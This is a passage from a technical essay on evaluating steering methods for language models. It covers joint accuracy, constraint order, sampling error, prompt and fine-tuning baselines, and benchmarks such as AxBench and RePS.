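The problem is averaging over answers before combining the scores. Kang and colleagues, like the first method in this example, average each score over all answers and then take the harmonic mean. An evaluator could instead take the harmonic mean of the scores on each answer, counting it as zero if any score is zero, and then average over answers. With yes-or-no scores, this is the same as joint accuracy and would distinguish the three rows.

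With graded scores, the gap is smaller but doesn't disappear. If one answer scores 1.0 for language and 0.2 for brevity, and another scores 0.2 and 1.0, both averages are 0.6, and so is their harmonic mean, but the harmonic mean of each answer's own scores is 0.33. Averaging first is useful when the evaluator measures each score on a different set of prompts, because no answer then has all the scores. But a high harmonic mean of averages is not evidence that individual answers combine the behaviours.

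The choice of score can also change how models rank. In Vasileva's results, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third of 15 by joint accuracy (39.4 per cent) and eleventh by mean per-constraint accuracy (42.1 per cent). Llama 3.1 405B had a higher mean, 46.4 per cent, but a joint accuracy of only 12.4 per cent. Gemini's failures were apparently concentrated in fewer answers. Formatting may be part of the reason, since Gemini put its answer inside the required tags only 47 per cent of the time. Without the tags, the checkers read the whole response, including any written reasoning, which could break many constraints at once.

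### Order variance

The three penguin instructions can appear in six orders, and a model may do better with some than with others. If A(π) is the joint accuracy for order π, Radevski and colleagues report the mean over all k! orders:

mean-order accuracy = (1/k!) Σ A(π)

They also report what they call order variance. For one combination it is

max A(π) − min A(π)

and they average this over all combinations. Despite its name, it is a range and not a variance.

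Running every order of the constraints prevents a method from scoring higher because its designers happened to choose a favourable one. It also treats methods equally when some are more sensitive to order than others, as steering tokens were with three behaviours. The number of orders rises quickly, from 2 for two constraints to 6 for three and 24 for four.

No single order of constraints would be fair to all models. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) gave models long lists of words to include in a report. With 150 to 200 words on the list, nearly all the models missed the later words more often than the earlier ones. With very long lists, the errors were spread more evenly. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews other work on order, including a study by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 favoured the early words of a list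 and Llama 3 8B favoured the late ones. Another study in the review, by Zeng and colleagues, found that models did best when the hardest constraints came first. Vasileva shuffled up to 12 constraints and found almost no link between position and success.

A developer sometimes needs the accuracy of the best order rather than mean-order accuracy. Suppose the six orders of three constraints score 70, 66, 62, 58, 54 and 50 per cent, so the mean is 60 and the order variance is 20 points. A developer who always uses the same three constraints can use the order that scores 70, but if users of a service add constraints in any order, its accuracy will be nearer the mean.

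The developer has to choose the order on one set of prompts and measure its accuracy on another, because the best of six results is partly luck. If all six orders had a true accuracy of 60 per cent and the evaluator tested each on its own 1,000 prompts, the highest measured accuracy would be about 2 points too high on average. The order variance would be about 4 points even though order made no difference. With two orders, it would be about 1.7 points. Using the same prompts for every order reduces this noise, but order variance still tends to grow with the number of orders, so figures for two and three constraints are not directly comparable.

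### Quality beside accuracy

Perfect joint accuracy doesn't show that an answer is useful, because the checkers would pass "nicht" repeated twenty times. Constraints can also make a model worse at the underlying task without making the text look odd. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which a requirement on the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 93 to 27 per cent.

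Radevski and colleagues use a judge that rates answers from 1 to 5, but only those that passed. This shows whether content suffers when steering succeeds, and an answer in the wrong language may be of no use to the developer anyway. But it means the judge rates a different set of answers for each method.

Suppose method A passes on 80 of 100 questions and method B passes on 40 of those 80, mostly the easier ones. Both methods average a rating of 4.9 on the 40 questions they both pass, and A averages 4.7 on its other 40. A's average rating across its passing answers is then 4.8 and B's is 4.9, so B looks slightly better even though A did equally well on the shared questions and passed 40 more.

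Judging only the successes also leaves out how a method fails. One method might miss the word limit by three words, while another produces nonsense. Both count as failures and neither affects the quality score, even though a developer would much prefer the first method.

The evaluator could have the judge rate every answer, or report the share that pass and are also good:

P(pass and good) = P(pass) × P(good | pass)

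If model A passes 80 per cent of the time and 90 per cent of its passing answers are good, 72 per cent of its answers are usable. An average rating can't replace the share of good answers in this calculation, because an average of 4.5 could come from equal numbers of 4s and 5s or from seven 5s for every rating of 1.

Harada and colleagues report a score of this type for code, counting the programs that pass all the tests and follow all the style rules. As they added rules, the share that passed the tests stayed fairly stable, but the share that also followed all the rules fell sharply.

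Jaroslawicz and colleagues had a judge rate the coherence of every report their models attempted, including those the team rejected and reran. Most models stayed coherent as the lists of required words grew, but o3 and o4-mini fell below the threshold for a plausible business report. With 500 required words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list.

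### Sampling error

A score from a limited number of prompts is an estimate. For n independent prompts and a joint accuracy of p, an approximate 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 1,000 prompts and an accuracy of 60 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 3 points either side, from 57 to 63 per cent. With 70 prompts, the number Kang and colleagues use for each condition, it would extend more than 11 points either side.

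If two methods each succeed on about 60 per cent of a separate set of 1,000 prompts, the confidence interval for the difference between them is about 4.3 points either side, so a lead of 3 points could easily be chance. Testing both methods on the same prompts usually gives a more precise estimate, because only the prompts on which they disagree affect the difference. If A alone succeeds on 80 of 1,000 shared prompts and B alone on 50, A leads by 3 points, with an interval of about 2.2 points either side.

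Pooling many combinations makes the interval very narrow. Radevski and colleagues use 1,000 prompts for each combination, and their main results, pooled over combinations and orders, have error bars of 0.1 to 0.3 points. These error bars show the precision of the average over the tested combinations, not how much accuracy varies between combinations or what to expect from a new one.

Suppose a method scores 90 per cent on 20 combinations of constraints and 30 per cent on 20 others. The pooled accuracy over 40,000 answers is 60 per cent, with a confidence interval of about half a point either side, although no combination scores near 60 per cent. If the 40 combinations are a random sample of those a developer might want, the interval for the average over all such combinations is about 9 points either side. Reporting each combination separately would show that the method works well for half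 and badly for the rest.

The small error bars also assume that all answers are independent, but answers to the same question under different orders or constraints are correlated because some questions are harder than others. Kutomanov cites Miller (2024), which found that allowing for related questions made standard errors up to three times as large on real benchmarks.

### How success falls as instructions are added

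Developers sometimes repeat a rule of thumb that models lose track of instructions when given more than 150 to 200. It comes from the study by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, who collected 500 business terms from the annual filings of American companies and asked 20 models from seven providers to write a report containing a given number of them. The number rose from 10 to 500 in steps of ten, with five runs at each step. A program searched the reports for the exact words, so "accountable" did not count as "accountability".

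The two best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, included nearly all the required words on lists of up to 150 words or more. GPT-4.1's score fell steadily as the lists grew, and GPT-4o's dropped early. With 500 required words, Gemini 2.5 Pro included 68 per cent, o3 62.8 per cent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 52.7 per cent and Qwen3 26.9 per cent.

These figures are mean per-constraint accuracies. The study doesn't report how often a model included every word, but that rate must have been far lower. A model that independently includes each word with a probability of 0.99 has only a 37 per cent chance of including all 100 words on a list.

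The figures are also out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a blog post by a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026. Three of the original models gave similar curves, though they differed by about 10 points at 500 words. The best new models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list. GPT-5.5 included about 99 per cent of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from a dip at 4,000, while DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half by the time the list reached 2,000. The post has not been peer reviewed, and its results for GPT-5.5 rest on 92 requests. Including 99 per cent of 5,000 words still leaves out 50, so few of those reports, if any, can have met every constraint.

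Mixed constraints are much harder to meet than lists of words. Vasileva combined up to 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types, including exact paragraph counts, forbidden letters and limits on word length. The test used 4,527 prompts, 15 models and only deterministic checkers. GPT-5.5 did best, but its joint accuracy dropped below 50 per cent at seven constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 dropped below 50 per cent at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other 12 models at three or fewer.

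GPT-5.5 could put 500 required words into a report, but it met seven mixed constraints less than half the time. The kind of constraint explains much of this difference. Including a required word hardly got harder as Vasileva added other constraints, presumably because the model only has to do it once. Compliance fell most for constraints that a model has to track throughout the answer, such as a word count. The penguin instructions for length and letter case also apply to the whole answer, so results on word lists may predict compliance with them poorly.

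Across all 15 models, joint accuracy fell from 70.7 per cent with one constraint to 5.7 per cent with eight and below 2 per cent with eleven. Accuracy with one constraint is low because some constraints, such as writing a sentence that correctly states its own word count, are hard even alone. A benchmark with easier constraints would give higher figures.

ManyIFEval, by Harada and colleagues, is easier in this sense. They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and attached one to ten instructions to each. In IFEval itself, the task changes along with the number of instructions, so the effect of adding instructions is hard to isolate. All ten models tested, from 2024 and early 2025, did worse as the number of instructions rose.

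In one comparison, 57.4 per cent of answers met all of five instructions and 21.3 per cent met all of ten when checked by programs. If the instructions were equally difficult and the failures independent, the pass rate per instruction would be about 89 per cent with five instructions and 86 per cent with ten. A small decline on each instruction can therefore accompany a large drop in the share of answers that meet them all. When GPT-4o judged the same answers, the joint figures were 81.5 and 65.7 per cent, so an evaluator who relied on it would have seen a much smaller decline.

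Rewriting the prompt seems to help little when there are many rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested lists of 10 to 160 rules, varying each list's format and its place in the prompt. Kutomanov reports that at 80 rules, almost no answer from the paper's five models followed every rule, whichever layout the prompt used. In Vasileva's tests, asking for a plan before the answer made no consistent difference.

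Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. If a model had an independent 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent of the time, a gain of 53 points over a single attempt. The largest gains were 22 to 24 points, compared with the 51 to 54 predicted if attempts were independent. Models apparently fail repeatedly on the same prompts.

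Models show a similar decline on prompts from real applications. *AGENTIF* (2025) tested them on instructions for AI agents, and performance generally fell as the instructions grew longer or contained more constraints. Longer instructions usually contain more constraints, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Kutomanov tries to remove such confounding by making every instruction the same kind of task. Each rule tells the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95 per cent of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19. This measures load more cleanly, but it doesn't show how many ordinary constraints the model can handle.

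### Constraints that cannot both be met

A low joint accuracy may also mean that the constraints contradict each other. No answer can be in both lower case and title case, or avoid the letter e and include the word "telephone", so every method scores zero on such pairs. If a tenth of the combinations in a test are contradictory, two methods that succeed on 80 and 70 per cent of the satisfiable combinations will score 72 and 63 per cent overall, which narrows the gap between them from 10 percentage points to 9.

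Answering in lower-case German is hard but possible, as the penguin answer shows. If the checkers are right, one answer that passes them all proves that the constraints are compatible for that question, but even a hundred failures don't prove that they conflict. Compatibility can also depend on the question, since 10 to 50 words is enough to explain why penguins can't fly but not to name every country in the world.

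Harada and colleagues tried to remove contradictions before testing. They kept 15 of IFEval's 25 types of instruction and combined only those they judged compatible. They dropped instructions about the language of the answer because these were hard to combine with others, so their results don't cover the German part of the penguin task.

Vasileva used a program to reject contradictory combinations of constraints. It blocked pairs that always clash and checked the arithmetic of the rest. For example, five sentences of at least 12 words each can't fit into 50 words. The program rejected about 32 per cent of combinations of four constraints and 98 per cent of combinations of twelve. The remaining combinations of twelve are therefore an unusual selection, with few of the constraints that restrict the rest of the answer.

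Vasileva also wrote 444 deliberately impossible prompts to see which constraint the models would give up. In the "telephone" case, they often included the word and never avoided the letter. No answer passed all the checks on any of these prompts, and Vasileva calls the checkers airtight on that basis. But the test can't detect a checker that fails good answers, only one that passes bad ones.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, attribute an important part of the decline as instructions accumulate to conflict between them. They built a benchmark with up to ten instructions per prompt and a score for the tension between instructions that helped explain the decline. Harada et al. and Vasileva found a steep decline even after filtering out contradictions, so outright conflict can't be the whole explanation. Milder tension, such as between instructions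 to write in German and to use lower case, would get through their filters and could still lower the pass rates. Elder et al. also tried correcting the answer after the model wrote it, which raised the instruction-following rate by up to 7 percentage points with two instructions and up to 4 with ten.

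## Why plain instructions and fine-tuning belong in the comparison

The value of a steering method that meets all three penguin constraints in 60 per cent of its answers depends on how often the same model meets them when the user writes out the three instructions. If written instructions work 30 per cent of the time, the method doubles the number of usable answers, but if they work 80 per cent of the time, the developer would do better to use them instead.

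The argument for the instruction baseline, in which the untouched model gets the wanted behaviours in writing, has three premises:

1. Researchers offer a steering method as a means of controlling what a model writes.
2. A means of control earns its cost only if it beats the cheaper means at hand, or improves the result when used together with them.
3. A written request is the cheapest means at hand, and instruction-tuned models already follow many such requests.

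If these hold, anyone who recommends a steering method for control has to compare it with a written request. The untouched model without an instruction is too weak to replace this baseline. It will almost never answer an English question in lower-case German, so nearly any working method will beat it by a wide margin.

Fine-tuning takes considerable compute, but it belongs in the comparison because it shows what the same model can do when its weights may change, which helps explain why another method fails. Suppose the written instruction and the steering method each produce correct lower-case German in 40 per cent of answers. If a LoRA adapter trained on the same examples reaches 90 per cent, the model can do the task and the examples were good enough, so the weakness lies in the steering method. If the adapter also stops at 40 per cent, the task may be too hard for this model, or the examples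 may be too few or too poor.

Fine-tuning also belongs in the comparison because a developer who can train a steering vector by gradient descent already has the examples, hardware and access needed to train a LoRA adapter instead. This applies less to vectors made by averaging activations, which need no gradients.

### When control is not the aim

The first premise isn't true of all steering research. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe steering through a model's internal features as "controlled damage" and expect it to be of limited use in products, but they value it as an experiment. If pushing the activations in some direction makes the model write about baseball, that direction helps cause the topic rather than merely correlating with it in one dataset. A prompt can't test this because it doesn't single out a direction. Such an experiment needs a push of the same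 size in a random direction as a control.

Jørgensen and Hansen also remark that the prompt baseline "can seem unfair", since the model's makers trained it to follow instructions. That complaint is reasonable when comparing how much methods achieve with a given amount of training. It matters much less to a developer, because the model already comes with the earlier training. Researchers can also limit their claim to beating older steering methods. That is real progress even if the method doesn't beat a prompt, but it doesn't justify recommending the method over one.

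Whether the third premise holds depends on the model and the behaviour. A base model, which has had no instruction training, may continue the user's text instead of obeying it, so examples in the prompt are the natural low-effort alternative there. Some behaviours are also hard to get from a model just by asking. Researchers can find out by asking the model and measuring the result. If the instruction baseline scores badly, they have strong evidence that their method is useful, which they would lack if they skipped the test.

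### How much the wording matters

A more serious difficulty is that "the written instruction" can mean many different prompts. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, measured how much a model's answers depend on the wording of a classification task. They had language models write rephrasings of the task description, ran 30 versions on each text, and computed a sensitivity score for each text x:

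S(x) = −Σ p(c|x) ln p(c|x) / ln C

Here C is the number of classes and p(c|x) is the average probability of class c over the 30 wordings. The score is 0 if the model always picks the same class and 1 if its picks are spread evenly over all the classes. With six classes, a text that the model assigns to one class for 15 wordings and to another for the other 15 scores about 0.39.

On a task of sorting questions into six types, the average sensitivity was 0.127 for Llama-3-70B and 0.223 for Mixtral-8x7B. On a dataset with 14 classes, adding a description of each class raised Mixtral's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.804 to 0.862 but lowered Llama 3's from 0.948 to 0.740. A prompt tuned for one model therefore may not be a strong baseline for another.

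Errica and colleagues also found that the ten questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive all asked for a date. They added one sentence to the prompt explaining that dates belong to the class "Number". Across the ten questions and 30 wordings, correct answers rose from 152 to 259 out of 300. A researcher who had tried only the original prompt would have badly underestimated what a prompt can do. However, they based the new sentence on these ten questions, so the gain on other questions may be smaller.

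Even small details of a prompt's format, such as punctuation, can affect accuracy. Ngweta, Kate and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLMs Robustness to Changes in Prompt Format Styles*, tested prompts with five examples each in ten formats, which differed in details such as spacing and field labels. On the six tasks reported for Llama-3-70B, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats ranged from 3.5 to 27.6 percentage points. On the task with the largest gap, accuracy ranged from 24.8 to 52.4 per cent. To reduce this variation, they wrote each example in a different format and had the model rewrite it in yet another. Accuracy on that task then ranged from 46.4 to 53.5 per cent. On a few other combinations of model and task, accuracy varied less with the ordinary prompts than with this method.

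Both studies used older models, mostly on tasks with one correct answer, so their figures don't apply to word limits or letter case. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) suggests that the problem persists. It reports that strong models can still fail a question in one answer format after solving it in another, although larger models are more consistent. However, changing the answer format is a bigger change than rewording a request.

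Prompting is sensitive to wording, so a fair comparison should test several wordings rather than leave prompts out. Steering has a similar weakness because its results depend on the layer and strength. A study that picks the best layer and strength but uses one arbitrary instruction as its baseline compares a tuned method with an untuned one. The space that prompts take up in the context window is a weaker objection, at least for instructions as short as the penguin ones.

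### AxBench, a test with one concept at a time

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, fine-tuning and many kinds of steering on one benchmark. It uses two open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The task is to answer a user's request while working in a given concept, such as "terms related to apple trees".

The concepts came from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as baseball, and a language model writes a label for it. To steer with a feature f, one sets its activity z_f to a chosen value α. Because the method keeps the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, this works out as

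a′ = a + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction. Steering with an SAE thus amounts to adding a steering vector, with a strength that depends on how active the feature already is.

AxBench used four sets of 500 concepts, taken from two layers of each model. Each concept had 144 training examples, half with the concept in the answer and half without. The prompts needed no training. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, wrote one for each concept, and the user's request followed it. One prompt, for example, told the model that it "must always incorporate the concept of baseball". The prompts could also include examples, so AxBench's prompt condition mixes the instruction and few-shot baselines.

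The test used ten requests per concept, five to choose the steering strength and five to measure the result. An LLM judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for containing the concept, doing what the user asked, and fluency. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three, or 0 if any of them is 0. If the concept is baseball and the user asks why penguins can't fly, a fluent explanation that never mentions baseball scores 0. An answer that explains it properly and mentions baseball, but in clumsy English, gets 2, 2 and 1 points, so it scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. Because the benchmark combines the scores within each answer before averaging over answers, a method can't do well by mentioning baseball in half its answers and explaining penguins in the other half.

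| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

For the prompt, the layer only indicates which set of concepts the model had to include. LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that trains small edits to the activations at several layers. ReFT-r1, which *AxBench* introduced, trains a single direction. Difference in means finds its direction by contrasting activations, much as was done for the German and lower-case vectors described earlier.

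Wu, Arora and colleagues conclude that prompting does best and fine-tuning second. This holds for the 9B model, where the prompt leads by about 0.3 points, but on the 2B model prompting and LoReFT are tied. The prompt's score rose by about 50% from the smaller model to the larger one while LoReFT's barely changed, as one would expect if larger models follow instructions better. Averaged over the four sets, difference in means scored 0.24 and the prompt scored 0.89, but a researcher who compared difference in means only with the unsteered model might have called it a success.

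The benchmark also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text, and difference in means was among the best at this. So a direction may carry information about what a model represents even if it is a poor way to control what the model writes.

AxBench supports the third premise, but mostly for topics, which a response can often cover with a single mention, whereas a word limit applies to the whole response. It also tests one concept at a time, so its results don't establish whether prompts keep their lead when a user asks for several behaviours.

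### Training better steering vectors

One reply to AxBench is that its steering vectors had poor training. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a group that overlaps with the AxBench team proposes a different training objective, called RePS. The usual objective teaches the steered model to reproduce answers that contain the concept. RePS uses pairs of answers to the same request x, one with the concept (yᶜ) and one without (y), and computes

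Δ⁺ = (β/|yᶜ|) log p(yᶜ | x, steered) − (1/|y|) log p(y | x, steered)

Training increases Δ⁺, so the steered model gives relatively more probability to the answer with the concept. Dividing by the lengths |yᶜ| and |y| keeps answer length from dominating the comparison. The weight β is larger when the unsteered model gives the answer with the concept a much lower probability than the other answer. A second term removes the direction from the activations and rewards the answer without the concept, so the same vector can also suppress a concept.

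Wu, Yu and colleagues tried RePS on three kinds of steering and added two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and 27B:

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, usual objective | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
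| LoRA, RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

Methods trained with RePS beat the prompt by up to 0.10 points on the smallest model, but the prompt stays ahead on the other three. Wu, Yu and colleagues describe the gap as substantially narrower. That is true for the first set of concepts on the 9B model, where the vector's deficit falls from 0.287 to 0.183, but the deficit falls only from 0.267 to 0.256 on the 12B model and from 0.319 to 0.278 on the 27B model. The 12B and 27B runs used 100 concepts and allowed much longer answers, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the smaller models, but within each column the prompt and the vector were tested under the same conditions.

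The same paper gives a different reason to steer. When users tried to persuade the model to ignore an instruction to avoid something, suppression with a vector was generally more robust than an instruction placed before the user's message. A developer might accept a lower average score for that robustness, so the second premise has to allow for more than one kind of benefit.

The table also shows why a fine-tuning baseline isn't an upper limit on performance. LoReFT's score falls to 0.436 on the 27B model, while the prompt scores more than twice as high on that model as on the 2B model. LoReFT's training probably went wrong, since a larger model is unlikely to be so much worse at learning to mention a concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a more thorough search for settings might help both LoReFT and LoRA. The vector's lead over them on the large models is therefore weak evidence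 that steering beats fine-tuning.

### Choosing better features

Jørgensen and Hansen defend SAEs by arguing that AxBench selected features using labels that were often wrong. If a feature labelled "baseball" really responds to sports statistics, strengthening it won't produce text about baseball, and the benchmark scores this as a failure of the SAE.

They made new labels from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own posts. For each feature, they measured how much of each post activated it and checked how well this predicted each tag. They required at least 50 posts per tag, dropped features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They tested these on Gemma-2-9B, choosing the strength for each pair separately from 20 values.

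For several forums, the chosen features scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench and far better than SAEs had there, but still worse than prompting. Their ratings for including the concept were now close to those of prompting, so most of the remaining gap must come from fluency and following the user's instructions. This fits the description of steering as damage, since the model does write about baseball but the rest of the answer gets worse.

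This is good evidence that the original test underestimated SAEs, but the new test is also easier. AxBench starts from a concept and looks for a way to produce it, as a developer would. Jørgensen and Hansen start from a very large set of features and keep those with the clearest labels, so their result doesn't show that a good feature exists for the behaviour someone wants. Their tags are also simpler than the AxBench labels, and the prompt scored better on them too. They took the LoRA figure from AxBench without training adapters for the new tags. LoRA might also have scored better on these tags, and then the features would no longer match it.

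They also found that the judge sometimes gave no points for the concept to answers that were about it or something close to it. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

After both replies, prompting still outperforms steering on all but the smallest models tested, though by less than AxBench suggested. No steering method in these studies combines several concepts in one answer, so other experiments are needed to measure prompting's lead on combinations.

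### The conditions of a strong comparison

A study of several behaviours at once needs more conditions than AxBench had, because a method may fail at producing each behaviour or at combining them. For the penguin question the full list would be:

| Condition | What the model gets | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Only the question | How often answers meet the constraints by chance |
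| Plain instruction | The question and the three sentences | What a developer gets by asking |
| Several paraphrases | The same, in perhaps ten wordings | How far that result depends on wording |
| Tuned prompt | The wording that does best on validation questions | What asking can achieve with some effort |
| Examples in the prompt | Other questions with short answers in lower-case German | What showing achieves without stating a rule |
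| Merged adapters | Separate adapters for language, length and letter case, added together | Whether separately trained parts combine |
| Joint adapter | One adapter trained on answers that meet all three constraints | What is reachable with examples of the combination |
| Hybrid | The three sentences and the steering | Whether steering adds to the instruction |

Leaving out some of these conditions can change a paper's conclusion. Suppose a new steering method has a joint accuracy of 65 per cent. With no control the model scores 1 per cent, merged adapters reach 40, the plain instruction 70, the tuned prompt 76, the hybrid 80 and the joint adapter 85. A paper that compares steering only with the untouched model and the merged adapters can truthfully report leads of 64 and 25 points. A paper that also includes the plain instruction and the hybrid has to report that steering alone scores 5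 points below the instruction, but it can also report that adding steering to the instruction gains 10 points.

The tuned prompt gained 6 of those 10 points through better wording, and steering might add less to a good prompt than to a mediocre one, so a fair hybrid would start from the tuned prompt. A control run with a random vector, or a vector for some unrelated behaviour, would help show whether any disturbance of the model has a similar effect. The developer doesn't need the vector if repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt brings the same gain.

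A company that writes its own system prompt can choose the best wording once, so the tuned prompt is the right baseline for it. If its users type their own requests, the average result across paraphrases is a better baseline, and the result for the worst wording shows what some of them will get. Reporting only the best wording would make prompting look more reliable than it is for these users.

Comparing the two adapter conditions separates the difficulty of combining behaviours from the difficulty of the behaviours themselves. In the example, the model can meet all three constraints in 85 per cent of answers with the joint adapter, but it does so in only 40 per cent with the merged adapters. If each adapter works well alone, that 45-point loss comes mainly from combining adapters that nobody trained together.

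Neither merged adapters nor a joint adapter is a close match for steering methods that use some combinations in training. The "and" token described earlier learns from combinations of behaviours, which merged adapters don't, while the joint adapter trains on the exact combination in the test. A closer match would be an adapter trained on the same combinations as the "and" token and tested on the same new ones. It would need a signal for which behaviours to show. If that signal were the written instructions, the adapter would be a way of fine-tuning the model to follow them better.

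Few studies can run every condition for every combination. The plain instruction and the hybrid should be the last conditions dropped, because they need no training beyond what the steering method requires and they bear directly on whether to use that method.

### Equal tuning, equal data and the cost of each method

A baseline's strength depends on how much effort researchers put into tuning it. Wu, Yu and colleagues took more care over this than most. For each combination of training objective and steering type, they used 72 runs to search for good settings on the Gemma-2 models and 168 on the Gemma-3 models.

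Their results show how much such care matters. For the first set of concepts on the 9B model, AxBench's own one-direction method, ReFT-r1, had scored 0.630. A steering vector with the usual objective scored 0.788 after the new search and a change in how training varied the steering strength. Switching the objective to RePS raised the score to 0.892, a gain of 0.104 over the retrained vector. Comparing RePS with the published ReFT-r1 score instead would have suggested a gain of 0.262. Tuning may not explain the whole difference between 0.630 and 0.788, since ReFT-r1 and the plain vector aren't identical, but none of that difference came from RePS.

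This study did not run a comparable search for the prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen likewise report an average for the prompt because, they say, it has no settings to choose. But a developer can vary its wording, the number of examples and its position relative to the question. Ngweta and colleagues list several programs that search for good prompts automatically, including the Automatic Prompt Engineer, which generates candidate instructions with a language model and selects among them. If steering gets 72 runs, a researcher could try 72 prompts, which would take less compute because none requires training. The lack of prompt tuning doesn't threaten AxBench's main conclusion, since the prompt won on the larger model anyway, but it would matter a great deal in a study where steering wins by a few points.

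As with the choice of the best order, the final measurement has to use fresh questions. If 72 settings all had a true accuracy of 60 per cent and each was tested on its own 600 questions, the best would appear to reach about 65 per cent. Searching the same number of settings for every method doesn't remove this error, because some methods give noisier results than others.

Equal data is harder to define, because the methods use data in different ways. The simplest rule is to give every trained method the same examples and to draw the examples in the prompt from the same pool. A prompt may hold only ten of the 144, which is a limit of the method that the researchers can state. RePS trains on pairs of answers, one with the concept and one without, so Wu, Yu and colleagues had to generate extra answers. The usual objective uses only the answer with the concept, so both objectives used the same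 requests, but RePS trained on more text.

Who wrote the training examples also matters. In AxBench, a stronger model wrote them, so training could in principle teach a small Gemma model something it wouldn't do on request. A steering token is trained to reproduce the effect of the written instruction, which is also the baseline, so a token that learned perfectly would only match it. If the token does better than the instruction, the researchers need to explain where the extra accuracy comes from, for example from training on many wordings at once.

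Finally, the second premise is about the resources a method needs, so a comparison should report them: the number of training examples, the computation for training and for the search, the storage per behaviour, the extra tokens or time per answer, and the required access to the model. A rough calculation shows why the search belongs in this list. Suppose a developer trains a vector on 144 examples of 200 tokens each, makes ten passes through them, and pays three times as much for a training token as for reading a prompt token. Training then costs as much as reading 864,000 tokens. If the vector replaces a 20-token instruction, the savings cover the training cost after about 43,000 requests. With a search of 72 such runs, that takes about 3.1 million requests, and more if the server keeps the processed instruction in memory instead of rereading it each time.

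## What earlier studies of multi-behaviour steering compared

Radevski and colleagues write that most earlier work on steering several behaviours at once treats combinations as a side experiment and offers only anecdotal evidence that they work. They say that only Stolfo and colleagues compared steering with a written instruction. They add that the study of Dynamic Activation Composition reports numbers without any baseline, and that the study of MAT-Steer compares the method only with in-context examples and fine-tuning.

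They are largely right about the written instruction but wrong about the other baselines. The first of these studies included examples in the prompt and an unsteered model, and the second tested nine rival methods, four of them steering methods. "Anecdotal" is also too harsh a description of the work by Stolfo and colleagues, who measured two pairings of constraints in a small test.

### The first attempts

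LM-Steer (Han and colleagues, 2024) applies a linear transformation to the vectors a model stores for each token in its vocabulary. The model compares its final activation with these vectors to choose the next token, so the transformation can, for example, make positive words more likely throughout a text. According to Radevski and colleagues, Han and colleagues claim that LM-Steer can combine behaviours but don't measure this. Radevski and colleagues also describe it as designed for loose preferences such as sentiment, so their later test of it on exact word ranges was a hard one.

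Also in 2024, Cao and colleagues trained steering vectors on preferences between answers. Radevski and colleagues consider Cao and colleagues' evidence on combinations anecdotal too, and say that both methods only interpolate between vectors made separately.

A third study from 2024, by van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots, did test combinations of behaviours, such as short-sightedness and wealth-seeking. It found merging several vectors into one "largely unsuccessful". Adding each vector at a different place in the model looked more promising, and Stolfo and colleagues adopted that approach. The lack of a strong baseline matters less for the negative result on merging, because we can tell that a method fails to produce the behaviours without comparing it with another method.

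### Dynamic Activation Composition

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, studied how strongly to steer at each point in an answer. They made their vectors from 30 pairs of prompts, each prompt containing four question-and-answer examples. One prompt in each pair showed the wanted behaviour and the other showed its opposite. Unlike most methods, theirs computes a separate vector for each position in the answer, by averaging the difference in activations over the 30 pairs.

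Steering only the first token often fails. When Mistral 7B was steered towards Italian in this way and asked to name two types of desert biomes, it began with "Due", Italian for "two", but then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering kept the answer in Italian, but produced nonsense at four times the basic strength.

Their method therefore sets the strength α for each token by how much steering would change the model's next choice:

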